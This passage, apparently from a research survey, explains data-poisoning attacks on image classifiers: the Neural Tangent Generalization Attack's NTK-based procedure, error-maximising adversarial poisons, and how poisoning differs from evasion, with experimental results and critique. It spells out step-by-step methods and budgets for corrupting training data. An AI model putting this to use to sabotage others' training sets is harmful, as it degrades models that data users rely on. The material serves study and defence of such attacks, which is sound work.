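Two training pictures might each have an NTK value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. K_nn then has eigenvalue 1.9 for the eigenvector (1, 1), in which both pictures have the same label, and 0.1 for the eigenvector (1, −1), in which their labels differ. The network therefore learns what the two pictures have in common 19 times faster than it learns to tell them apart.

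The range is wider in real data. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.0457 has almost the same value for every digit, so learning it does little more than correct the average output. According to the formula, when a network has learned 99% of this pattern, it has learned only about 10% of the pattern with eigenvalue 0.00108 and 8% of the one with 0.00078.

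The smallest eigenvalue therefore determines how long the network takes to fit its training data completely, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size η, because each step multiplies the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, and the error grows if ηλ is more than 2. The threshold for η in the theorem of Lee and colleagues is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

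Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early. Patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, and a trainer who stops in time never fits them. Early stopping also means that a poisoner's perturbation has little effect if it works through a pattern the network hasn't yet learned.

### An example with one training point

A simple example is the model f(x) = wx, whose single weight w starts at zero. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so its NTK is xx′. The model is linear in w, so the kernel stays constant during training, and the formula's only approximation is that the training steps are small.

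The training set is one point, x = 0.2, with label 1. The validation set is one clean point, also at 0.2 with label 1. The poisoner may move the training point but not change its label. K_nn is x² and K_mn is 0.2x, so the prediction at the validation point is

(0.2/x) (1 − exp(−ηt x²))

| Training point | ηt = 10 | ηt = 100 | Training never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (clean) | 0.330 | 0.982 | 1 |
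| −0.1 | −0.190 | −1.264 | −2 |
| −0.2 | −0.330 | −0.982 | −1 |

With the clean point, the prediction rises towards the correct value of 1. If the poisoner moves the training point below zero, the model needs a negative weight to produce the label 1 there, and a negative weight gives the wrong sign at 0.2.

Which poison does more harm depends on when the trainer stops. Fitting a point at −0.2 requires a weight of −5. Fitting a point at −0.1 requires a weight of −10, which makes the final error at the validation point larger. But the eigenvalue is x², which is 0.04 for the point at −0.2 and 0.01 for the point at −0.1, so the model learns the point at −0.1 at a quarter of the speed. The point at −0.2 does more harm until ηt reaches about 61, and after that the point at −0.1 does. If the sign of the output decides the class, both poisons cause a misclassification at ηt = 10 and at ηt = 100,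 but they differ in the validation loss, which the poisoner maximises.

### What the poisoner gains

The prediction formula contains no trained parameters, whose dependence on the perturbations made the two-level problem so expensive. The perturbations P affect the prediction only through the similarities in K_nn and K_mn, and for an infinitely wide network the NTK is an explicit function of the two pictures, which software can compute layer by layer. The poisoner can put the formula in place of the inner problem:

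choose P to maximise L_val(K_mn K_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K_nn t)) Y), with every entry of P between −ε and ε

This is an ordinary one-level problem, so, as Yuan and Wu point out, the poisoner can compute the gradient with respect to P without working backwards through the training steps. The poisoner applies the chain rule from the validation loss back through the predictions and the two matrices to the colour values of the training pictures.

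Hayase and Oh (2022) make the same kind of substitution for backdoor attacks in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, but warn that poison designed for a kernel might not work on an actual network.

The gradient still only shows the effect of small changes to the training data, as the one-point example illustrates. At ηt = 10, a poisoner who follows the gradient of the validation loss lowers the training point from 0.2, towards the harmful negative values. At ηt = 100, the same method raises the point. Raising it to 0.25 reduces the prediction from 0.982 to 0.798, but lowering it to −0.1 would reduce the prediction much further, to −1.264.

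The computation the formula requires doesn't grow with the length of the training run or the number of parameters, but it grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For 50,000 training pictures, K_nn has 2.5 billion entries, and the usual methods for inverting it take time proportional to the cube of the number of pictures. Yuan and Wu's attack therefore divides large training sets into blocks.

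## The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack

Yuan and Wu named their attack the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA). The poisoner sets aside some clean pictures for validation, chooses a kernel, a budget ε and a stopping time t, and then runs a short loop:

1. Start with perturbations P that lie within the budget.
2. Add P to the training pictures and compute the kernel tables K_nn and K_mn.
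3. Use the two tables to predict the outputs on the validation pictures at time t, and compute the gradient G of the validation loss with respect to P.
4. Replace P with P + α sign(G), which moves every entry up or down by the same amount α.
5. Clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε.
6. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

The poisoner never trains a network. *Data Poisoning Method and Data Poisoning Apparatus* (2023), a patent application for the same method, specifies random starting values for P.

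The kernel tables depend on P, so the poisoner has to recompute them in every round. Both pictures in each K_nn pair carry perturbations, but in K_mn only the training picture does. Yuan and Wu computed the kernels with a software library that Novak, Xiao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangents* (2019). The user specifies a network's layers, and the library computes how an infinitely wide version would behave under gradient descent.

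Step 4 uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. This suits a budget that limits each colour value separately. For a small change Δ, the validation loss rises by about the inner product of G and Δ. If no entry may change by more than α, the greatest possible rise is α times the sum of the absolute values in G, which the poisoner gets by moving every entry by α in the direction that raises the loss. A step proportional to the gradient would mostly change the few colour values with the largest gradients, and those would soon reach their limit.

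On CIFAR-10, Yuan and Wu set α to 0.003, about three-quarters of one level on the scale from 0 to 255. Ten such steps can move a colour value by at most 0.03, just under the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). On MNIST they used steps of 0.04 with a budget of 0.3. A value that starts at zero and always moves the same way would reach 0.32 in the eighth round, so the poisoner clips it to 0.3.

### Choosing the stopping time

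The stopping time t is the number of training steps after which the poisoner wants the surrogate to do badly. The prediction formula from the previous section shows why this choice changes the poison. When ηt is small, exp(−ηK_nn t) is close to I − ηtK_nn. The inverse of K_nn then cancels, which leaves

f_m(t) ≈ ηt K_mn Y

Early in training, the prediction for a clean picture is a sum of the training labels, each weighted by the kernel similarity between that label's training picture and the clean one. The poisoner can do damage by altering a training picture of a ship to make it less similar to clean ships or more similar to clean birds.

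If training never stops, the poisoner can exploit every pattern in the training labels, including those with tiny eigenvalues. Early stopping makes such poison useless, so the patent application recommends a small training time t, "such as 8 or 64".

### Joint perturbations and blocks

K_nn contains the similarity between every pair of training pictures, so the gradient for one picture depends on the current perturbations of all the others. Yuan and Wu call the resulting perturbations collaborative and argue that each can be faint because the damage comes from their combined effect. Perturbations from the Return Favor Attack lack this coordination. K_nn drops out of the small-t approximation, so early in training the perturbations affect one another only through the loss. This suggests that the advantage of coordination grows with t.

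Joint optimisation requires a lot of memory. At four bytes per entry, K_nn for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would take up 10 gigabytes, and the poisoner also has to differentiate through its inverse and its matrix exponential. Blockwise NTGA needs less memory because it splits the training set into groups of b pictures and poisons each group as if it were the whole training set. The poisoner then needs only the b × b squares along the diagonal of K_nn. With b = 4,000, each square takes up 64 megabytes.

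The blocks don't depend on one another, so several machines can work on them in parallel, but the changes to pictures in different blocks can't be chosen together. A block can still be too large for memory, and Yuan and Wu advise users of their code to reduce the block size when this happens, especially with a convolutional kernel.

### The experiments

Yuan and Wu poisoned MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 2,600 photographs of bulbuls and jellyfish from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet, which is about three times the CIFAR-10 budget. They poisoned the whole training set in all the main experiments.

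They built two surrogates. The first, GP-FNN, is the average prediction of infinitely wide, fully connected networks with five layers. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The second, GP-CNN, has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It omits pooling layers, which average over neighbouring positions, because the kernel takes much more computation with pooling. Both surrogates assume squared loss and gradient descent on the full dataset.

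The poisoned data then went to five real networks:

- FNN, a fully connected network with 512 units in each hidden layer
- FNN-ReLU, the same network with a different nonlinearity
- CNN, a small convolutional network with 64 channels
- ResNet-18
- DenseNet-121

FNN and CNN have the same layers as the two surrogates, but at ordinary widths. Tests on these two with the matching surrogate are grey-box, and the rest are black-box. Unlike the surrogates, all the real networks trained on small random batches. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and FNN-ReLU also used cross-entropy instead of squared loss. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 trained on randomly shifted and flipped pictures, a common way to improve generalisation. All the networks used early stopping, and each result is an average over five runs.

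Yuan and Wu give different validation splits in the paper and its supplement. In the paper, they say they held back 15% of each training set, which comes to 9,000 pictures for MNIST, 7,500 for CIFAR-10 and 390 for ImageNet. In the supplement, the figures are 10,000, 10,000 and 190. The ImageNet block size also differs, at 1,000 in the paper and 2,220 in the supplement. These differences probably don't affect the main findings, but anyone who wants to reproduce the experiments will have to guess which description is right.

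### How far accuracy fell

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional surrogates gave these clean test accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Clean data | Return Favor Attack | DeepConfuse | NTGA (t = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNN | 49.57 | 41.31 | 32.59 | 28.81 |
| FNN-ReLU | 54.55 | 46.87 | 35.06 | 32.11 |
| CNN | 78.12 | 73.80 | 44.84 | 40.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 89.54 | 41.10 | 33.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.71 | 90.50 | 54.99 | 37.79 |

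NTGA did the most damage to every network. It removed about 72% of ResNet-18's accuracy gain over chance. Randomly flipping and shifting the training pictures didn't prevent this, although stronger countermeasures do. In an example published with Yuan and Wu's code, DenseNet-121 reached nearly 100% accuracy on the poisoned training pictures but about 37% on clean test pictures.

The most extreme results came from MNIST, where the budget is largest. With the GP-FNN surrogate and t = 512, the accuracy of FNN fell from 96.26% to 1.20%, far below chance. The Return Favor Attack only reduced it to 74.23%. The convolutional network was less affected, with a lowest accuracy of 15.64%.

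NTGA was weaker on the ImageNet photographs. ResNet-18 fell from 99.80% to 76.40%, losing a little under half of its gain over chance. The lowest accuracy for any network was 62.40%, for CNN. These figures are less precise than the others. Yuan and Wu followed the selection of photographs used by Feng and colleagues, who describe a test set of only 100 pictures, so each picture accounts for one percentage point of accuracy in each run.

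Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that NTGA beats the two baselines in black-box tests but not in grey-box ones. The original grey-box results contradict the second claim. On MNIST, for example, the convolutional network's test accuracy fell to 46.21% with DeepConfuse and 15.64% with NTGA.

A better reason to doubt the comparison with DeepConfuse is that it did far worse in these experiments than in its original ones. With nearly identical budgets, Feng and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 0.25% on MNIST and 54.2% on the bulbuls and jellyfish, while the lowest accuracies Yuan and Wu reported for DeepConfuse were 15.48% and 90.80%. Yuan and Wu ran the released code but with a different surrogate. For the colour photographs, they replaced the original network, which had five convolutional layers and pooling, with the plainer design that matched GP-CNN. They also tested on different networks. The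 change of surrogate may well have weakened DeepConfuse, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong later found DeepConfuse stronger than NTGA in their own test. NTGA clearly works on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but these results don't establish that it works better than DeepConfuse at its best.

### The effect of the stopping time

Yuan and Wu tried six stopping times. This selection of results shows how much the best choice varies:

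| Data, surrogate and network | t = 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GP-FNN, FNN | 3.95 | 4.08 | 2.57 | 1.20 | 5.80 | 88.87 |
| CIFAR-10, GP-FNN, FNN | 36.05 | 35.01 | 32.57 | 25.95 | 20.63 | 43.61 |
| CIFAR-10, GP-CNN, ResNet-18 | 34.74 | 33.29 | 34.92 | 44.75 | 52.51 | 81.45 |
| ImageNet, GP-FNN, ResNet-18 | 76.40 | 87.80 | 91.00 | 94.80 | 98.40 | 98.80 |

Poison made for endless training (t = ∞) is nearly useless against most networks. To see why, Yuan and Wu used the formula to track the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a very long training run. This poison eventually did the most damage, but only after about a million steps, and a trainer who used early stopping would have finished long before then. The stopping points they read off the accuracy curves agreed closely with the results for the real FNN. A poisoner could therefore use the curves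 to choose t without training anything, at least if the trainer's network resembles the surrogate.

The best t depends on the network, which a black-box poisoner doesn't know. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks were most vulnerable when t was large, and convolutional networks generally when it was small. Yuan and Wu think this is because convolutional networks need fewer examples to learn from images. The headline figures use the t that worked best for each case, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. This hardly matters for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where every t from 1 to 64 gave an accuracy between 33% and 35%. It matters a good deal on ImageNet. With the GP-FNN surrogate, ResNet-18's accuracy was 76% at t = 1, but would have been about 88% or 91% at the patent application's suggested values of 8 or 64.

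The stopping time also changes what the perturbations look like. With a small t they are low-frequency, varying gradually across the picture, while with a large t they vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Yuan and Wu connect this to earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. They note that at t = 1, the perturbed ImageNet photographs differ from the originals almost only in hue. The Return Favor Attack produces high-frequency noise, and the frequency of DeepConfuse's perturbations falls in between.

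### Block size and running time

To measure the value of joint optimisation, Yuan and Wu poisoned CIFAR-10 with four block sizes, using GP-FNN:

| Pictures per block | FNN | CNN | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.20 | 77.75 | 89.78 | 91.14 | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 37.02 | 69.02 | 80.34 | 83.81 | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22.84 | 47.33 | 49.61 | 58.40 | 3.5 minutes |
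| 4,000 | 20.63 | 36.05 | 39.68 | 47.36 | 34 minutes |

Poisoning each picture alone had almost no effect. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 31 points when the block of pictures poisoned together grew from 100 to 1,000, and by another ten at 4,000, the largest size tested. An attacker with enough memory for larger blocks could probably lower it further.

Yuan and Wu conclude that collaboration between perturbations is a key to NTGA's success. That is plausible, but larger blocks also make the surrogate more realistic. With b = 1, the surrogate is a network trained on a single picture. A network trained on 4,000 pictures is a much better approximation of one trained on 50,000, even if the perturbations don't coordinate. One could separate the two effects by using a large K_nn but optimising the perturbations one at a time, with the other pictures left clean. The results for blocks of 4,000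 are identical to the main results for t = 4,096, so this test apparently used a large t, where coordination should matter most. The test doesn't show how much block size matters for the convolutional surrogate at t = 8, which produced the best result against ResNet-18.

"Neural Tangent GeneralizationAttacks" also states that NTGA starts to do more damage than DeepConfuse at a block size of about 1,000. Judging by the DeepConfuse results in the main experiments, this is true for the two fully connected networks but not for the other three. ResNet-18, for example, had a test accuracy of 49.61% under NTGA with blocks of 1,000, compared with 41.10% under DeepConfuse. NTGA needed blocks of 4,000 to do more damage than DeepConfuse to every network.

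The times in the table are probably for a single block, since Yuan and Wu say elsewhere that poisoning CIFAR-10 takes five hours with blocks of 4,000. Ten blocks at 34 minutes each would take a little under six hours. If the times are per block, all the blocks of 1,000 together would take between two and three hours, and the larger blocks would take only about twice as long overall.

NTGA takes about five hours on one graphics processor. That is much faster than DeepConfuse, which takes days, but slow by later standards. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a comparison in which NTGA took 5.2 hours and a newer attack, which perturbs pictures against a single pretrained network, took about half an hour.

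### One step or ten

The supplement contains a faster version of the attack that takes a single step as large as the whole budget. This cut the time for a block of 4,000 images from 34 minutes to 3.5. Yuan and Wu report that the strength of the attack "does not seem to significantly change", which holds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With GP-CNN and t = 8, ResNet-18's accuracy was 32.46% after one step and 33.29% after ten.

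On MNIST with a t of 512, the attack reduced FNN's accuracy to 1.20% after ten steps, but only to 44.02% after one. For the convolutional network at the same t, accuracy was 19.25% after ten steps and 81.13% after one. The gap between one step and ten was much smaller at small values of t. A single step of 0.3 is probably too large for the gradient at the starting point to be a good guide, especially at a large t, where the prediction depends on the data in a more complicated way.

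### Sensitivity to the kernel's settings

The kernel also depends on how widely the imagined networks' starting weights and biases (constants that units add to their inputs) vary. Yuan and Wu tested four pairs of settings, all on the "critical line", where the difference between two inputs neither shrinks to nothing nor grows uncontrollably as the signals pass through many layers. ResNet-18's accuracy after poisoning ranged from 35.98% to 40.18%, and FNN's from 19.40% to 21.05%. The attack therefore needs no fine tuning along this line, but Yuan and Wu tested no settings away from it.

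The loop would also run with other kernels. The patent application lists several unrelated to neural networks, including some for comparing strings of text. But the main reason to expect the poison to work on a neural network is that the formula describes how one trains, and with those kernels it no longer would.

### Why the poison transfers

Yuan and Wu offer two explanations for NTGA's success against networks that differ from its surrogate.

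The first is that the surrogate represents many networks. Its prediction is the mean over all random starting weights, so the poison can't depend on the peculiarities of one trained network. The networks in this average are also infinitely wide. Yuan and Wu cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, and conclude that the surrogate can represent target networks of any architecture.

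Averaging over starting weights is a good reason to expect transfer between networks that differ only in their random initialisation, but it doesn't explain transfer from a fully connected surrogate to ResNet-18. The theorem doesn't help much either, because it concerns the functions that some choice of weights could produce, while the poisoner needs to know which function gradient descent will find from a particular training set. Two architectures that can both represent any function may still learn quite different things from the same images.

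Yet the attack does transfer between architectures. On CIFAR-10, GP-FNN's poison reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 36.53% at t = 64, about three points worse than GP-CNN's best result. To explain this, Yuan and Wu cite a finding that infinitely wide convolutional networks behave much like fully connected ones if they don't average over all positions in the image before the final layers. This would explain why the two surrogates produce similar poison, and Yuan and Wu observe in the supplement that the perturbations do look alike. But it doesn't explain why either kind works on ResNet-18, which does average over positions.

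Their second explanation is about the loss surface, meaning the validation loss as a function of the training data. If the surface is jagged, gradient ascent may climb a narrow peak that exists only for the surrogate. On a smooth surface it is more likely to reach a broad hill, and poison found there should still do damage if the target network's surface has a slightly different shape. Demontis and colleagues had made a similar argument about surrogates whose loss varies less, but they found such stability mostly in simpler models, while Yuan and Wu look for it in wider ones.

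As evidence, Yuan and Wu computed the Hessian of the loss with respect to the poisoned training data, not the parameters. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction. They compared the 100 largest eigenvalues for fully connected networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer and for convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. The eigenvalues became more even as the networks got wider, which they interpret as a smoother loss surface. They expect an infinitely wide network to have the smoothest surface and therefore give the best transfer.

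Yuan and Wu's measurement supports the first half of their argument, that width makes the surface smoother, at least near the points where they took it. The second half, that smoothness improves transfer, is untested. A direct test would be to make poison with surrogates of increasing width and check whether it does more damage to the same target. The comparison with the baselines doesn't isolate this effect, because NTGA differs from them in its whole procedure, not only in the width of its surrogate. Yuan and Wu also cite the success of the one-step attack as a sign of smoothness. By the same reasoning, the weak one-step results on MNIST suggest that the surface is much less smooth when t is large.

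In the supplement, Yuan and Wu varied the target's depth and the spread of its starting weights, in 1,200 combinations. They made all the poison with a single surrogate of depth five, and it worked well across this range. Small-t poison was most effective against targets that stopped early. To save computation, they used only 512 training pictures and predicted each target's accuracy with the kernel formula instead of training it. The targets were therefore infinitely wide, like the surrogate, so this test can't measure how the poison transfers to networks of ordinary width.

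## How changing training data differs from changing test inputs

An evader, who alters inputs to a finished model, often works within the same budget of 8/255 as a poisoner. The evader takes the trained parameters θ* as they are and looks for a perturbation δ of a single picture x with label y:

choose δ to maximise L(θ*, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Finding a change to a test input involves no training run. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The simplest attack then moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and clips the result to the budget after each one, much as NTGA does with training pictures.

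Demontis and colleagues use the same gradient-ascent loop for evasion and poisoning and change only the quantity the attacker maximises. In poisoning, that quantity also depends on the training run.

| | Evasion attack | Generalisation attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | an input to a finished model | the training data |
| The model's parameters | stay the same | come out differently |
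| What the attacker must predict | the model's response to one input | the result of someone else's training run |
| When the harm appears | as soon as the model receives the altered input | after training, on unaltered inputs |
| Predictions affected | those for altered inputs | potentially all of them |
| Remedy | discard the altered input | retrain without the poison, or in a way that resists it |

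An evader can study a finished model and, even without its parameters, may be able to send it pictures and see its outputs. A poisoner has to act before the model exists, but needs no access afterwards. This suits data owners, who will never see the pictures that a stranger later gives the model. An evader has to alter every picture they want the model to get wrong. Some evasion perturbations work on a whole test set, as Huang and colleagues mention, but the evader still has to add them to each picture. *Witches' Brew* (2020) points out that a backdoor attacker needs access to both training data and test inputs, because the trigger must be present in both.

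The two attackers also differ in whether they can try again. If an evasion attempt fails, the evader can compute another perturbation against the same model. Data owners can't change their pictures after release, and *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) notes that this puts them at a disadvantage against a trainer who knows the data is perturbed. That trainer can choose a training method with the perturbation in mind. A trainer who doesn't know can't fix the problem by starting again from new random parameters, because the poison is still in the data.

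### Two derivatives of the same formula

The kernel formula makes the difference between the attacks exact. Write k(x, X) for the row of NTK values between a query x and the training pictures, and collect everything that depends only on the training pictures and the stopping time in one matrix, A = K_nn⁻¹(I − exp(−ηK_nn t)). The prediction for x is then

f(x) = k(x, X) A Y

An evader differentiates with respect to x. Only the similarities between the query and the training pictures change, while A stays constant:

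∇_x f(x) = ∇_x k(x, X) A Y

A poisoner differentiates with respect to the training perturbations P, which appear in both places:

df(x)/dP = (dk(x, X)/dP) A Y + k(x, X) (dA/dP) Y

The last term is the response of training to the changed data, and evasion has nothing like it.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, turned the evader's derivative into an attack. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the altered picture is

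x̃ = x − yε sign(∇_x k(x, X) A Y)

The derivation converts the output into a probability σ(f) with the sigmoid function and takes the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the picture is (σ(f) − ŷ)∇_x f(x), where ŷ is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. Since σ(f) lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor σ(f) − ŷ is negative for the positive class and positive for the negative class, however confident the model is. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, so this factor reduces to −y. With more than two classes, the evader lowers the score of the correct class and raises the others in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them.

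This evader needs the network's architecture and training set, but not its weights, and can compute the perturbations before training begins. Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, trained on MNIST and on the cars and planes in CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the kernel's perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the network's own weights, and both eventually drove it to 0%. The conditions favoured the kernel because the networks were wide, the steps were small and every step used the whole training set.

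In the one-point example from the kernel section, f(x) = wx trains on a point at 0.2 with label 1. At ηt = 100 the weight is 4.908, so the output for a clean test point at 0.2 is 0.982. If an evader shifts the test point to −0.1 while its correct label remains 1, the output falls to −0.491, which has the wrong sign. The shift doesn't change the weight, so the model will still be right about the next clean point at 0.2.

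If a poisoner shifts the training point from 0.2 to −0.1 instead, the weight becomes −6.321. The output for the clean test point is then −1.264, and the output changes sign for every other nonzero query too.

The derivatives at the starting position have opposite signs. The output changes at a rate of 4.908 as the test point rises, but at −4.176 as the training point rises. The second rate is the sum of 4.908 from the changed similarity and −9.084 from the response of training. Because the model is linear in x, the evader's derivative predicts the effect of the whole shift exactly, whereas the poisoner's would wrongly predict a rise to about 2.2.

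### Adversarial examples as training data

Pictures altered for evasion go by the name of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues used them as training data. They trained a network on clean pictures, froze its parameters θ*, and solved

choose P to maximise L_train(θ*, P), with every entry of P between −ε and ε

To make error-maximising poison, also called adversarial poison, the poisoner solves the evasion problem for every training picture, keeps the labels correct and publishes the result as a training set. Because the model's parameters are fixed, perturbing the training pictures doesn't change the loss on clean pictures, so that loss has no gradient to follow. Fowl and colleagues instead maximise the loss on the perturbed pictures. This objective doesn't directly account for how the perturbations will affect the model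 that the trainer ends up with.

In the class-targeted version, the poisoner picks a wrong class g(y) for each class y, with no two classes sharing the same one, and minimises the frozen network's loss on the wrong labels:

choose P to minimise the average of L(θ*, x + δ, g(y))

Every ship might move towards "bird" and every bird towards "truck", while the ships keep the label "ship" and the birds the label "bird".

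Mathematically, this is a case of the Return Favor Attack. Renaming the clean network's outputs, so that its score for "bird" becomes the score for "ship" and so on, produces a network that classifies clean pictures badly. Lowering the renamed network's loss on the correct labels is the same as lowering the original network's loss on the wrong ones. Renaming the outputs needs only the training data, whereas Chan-Hon-Tong had used the test set to obtain bad parameters.

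The class-targeted attack with 250 PGD steps reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, compared with 19.93% for the error-minimising perturbations of Huang and colleagues. Fowl and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are more effective than recent methods designed for poisoning. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, rebuilt the poison from the published code and got 8.15%. They also found that the comparison depends on when training stops. Clean test accuracy rose as high as 57.30% with this poison before it collapsed, but never exceeded 33.77% with the error-minimising poison. A trainer with clean validation images could have stopped near the peak.

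An attack can work without the response term, and in the one-point example leaving the term out helps. The frozen model has a weight of 4.908, so an error-maximising poisoner lowers the training point to raise its loss. With a budget of 0.3, the point ends up at −0.1, the harmful position described above. A poisoner who follows the exact gradient instead raises the point to 0.5, which only brings the output down to 0.4. Because the example has only one number and one weight, it doesn't show how often this happens with photographs.

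### Why 250 steps worked where 20 had failed

Huang and colleagues had already tried error-maximising perturbations, using 20 PGD steps against a pretrained ResNet-18 to compute a separate perturbation for each image. A network trained on the perturbed images still generalised well. They thought this was understandable because networks were known to withstand small noise of this kind in training, and because a perturbation chosen separately for each image has no explicit correlation with the label.

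Liu and colleagues attribute the later success to the number of steps. But the class-targeted attack also supplies the correlation that Huang and colleagues found missing, because every ship moves towards the same wrong class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues provide evidence that separates the two. They made class-targeted poison with different numbers of steps, trained ResNet-18 on it, and measured how well each set of perturbed pictures worked as an evasion attack on four other networks that had trained on clean data. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

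| Perturbation | Perturbed pictures that the clean networks misclassify | Final clean test accuracy after poisoning | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34 | 61.84 | 83.43 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26 | 11.59 | 45.02 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70 | 8.15 | 57.30 |
| PGD with momentum, 250 steps | 38.12 | 12.36 | 70.20 |
| Recolouring, warping and added noise, 100 steps | 91.13 | 80.00 | 80.31 |

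The poisoner used ResNet-50 for both the 10-step and the 100-step PGD poison, so the fall from 61.84% to 11.59% is good evidence that the number of steps matters and that targeting alone wasn't enough. The comparison between 100 and 250 steps is weaker evidence because the 250-step poison came from ResNet-18.

An evader can stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, but extra steps help a poisoner by bringing the model closer to the greatest confidence in the wrong answer that the budget permits. Demontis and colleagues note that perturbations that make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer transfer better than those that barely cross the boundary between two classes. The 10-step pictures rarely fooled the other networks, so they probably contained little that a new network would learn from.

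Transfer can't be the whole explanation, though. The combination of recolouring, warping and noise fooled the clean networks about as often as 250-step PGD, yet a model trained on images altered this way reached 80% accuracy. PGD with momentum fooled the clean networks less than half as often and still made a strong poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' results clearly support their conclusion that a stronger evasion attack doesn't necessarily make a stronger poison. They also find that when networks learn a poison quickly, their highest accuracy during training tends to stay low, but they leave open what else the successful poisons have in common.

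### Features that predict labels but are fragile

Fowl and colleagues explain their attack with an idea about why evasion works. A feature is any function of a picture that gives evidence about its label. Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature useful if it predicts labels better than guessing, and robust if it still gives the right label for a fair share of pictures after the worst perturbation within the budget. Many features are useful but non-robust, and a tiny perturbation can switch them from one class to another. These features tend to look like noise to people. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds them in medical pictures too, so they aren't limited to web photographs.

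On this account, an evader who gets a network to classify a picture of a ship as a bird has added fragile features of birds to the picture. A person still sees a ship, because its robust features have hardly changed. If the picture is then used to train a new network, with the label "ship", that network learns to associate the fragile features of birds with ships. Clean photographs of birds have those features too, so the network labels them as ships.

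On this account, accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from chance because the network has learned real features of each class and attached them to the wrong labels. Fowl and colleagues tested this by labelling each perturbed picture with the class it had been moved towards, so that a ship perturbed towards "bird" was labelled "bird". To a person, nearly every label in this training set is wrong, but networks trained on it were useful on clean photographs. Tsilivis and Kempe describe a similar experiment by Ilyas and others in 2019, which introduced this explanation of evasion.

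For class-targeted poison, the relabelled training set differs from the poisoned one only in the names of the classes, so a network learns the same thing from both. The accuracy after relabelling is the share of clean pictures that the poisoned network assigned to one particular wrong class, such as birds it classified as ships. High accuracy after relabelling means that the poisoned network's mistakes were systematic, as the account predicts.

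Fowl and colleagues also generated perturbations using a network made robust by adversarial training, and these worked poorly as poison. This fits the account too, since a robust network relies less on fragile features, so an attack on it inserts fewer of them.

The kernel offers a more direct view of these features. Tsilivis and Kempe split the fully trained prediction into one part for each eigenvector v_i of K_nn, with eigenvalue λ_i:

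f_i(x) = λ_i⁻¹ k(x, X) v_i v_iᵀ Y

Each part is a feature, which they tested on clean and perturbed pictures. For a photograph of a car, one of the leading features seemed to correspond to its dominant colour and another to horizontal edges. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many useful but fragile features had smaller eigenvalues. A wide network learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first, so its early learning relies mostly on robust features. This might explain the peak of 57.30% in the experiment of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, because the network would first learn from the ships' robust features, which have the correct label, and only later from the fragile features of birds. Nobody has tested that explanation on the poisoned networks.

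Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. Bugs should make poor poison, because a newly trained network won't have the same blind spots. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites 2023 work arguing that fragile features are useful only when a model trains on labels. If so, error-maximising poison might have little effect on a model that learns from images without labels.

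The account also doesn't cover all generalisation attacks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class its own random pattern and added it to all of that class's training pictures, which reduced ResNet-18's final accuracy to 11.64%. Clean photographs don't contain these patterns, so the network can't have learned from them to associate real features with the wrong classes.

### What robustness to one attack implies about the other

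A model that makes little use of fragile features should resist both evasion and error-maximising poison. This is one reason why adversarial training, which researchers developed against evasion, also recovers much of the accuracy lost to poisoning. In experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that models whose loss changes less when the input changes were less vulnerable to both attacks. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can produce such models.

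But a smaller response to the input doesn't guarantee correct answers. If training in the one-point example stops at ηt = 10, the weight is only 1.648. Shifting the test point to −0.1 then gives an output of −0.165, and shifting the training point gives −0.190. Both errors are much smaller than at ηt = 100, but both outputs still have the wrong sign.

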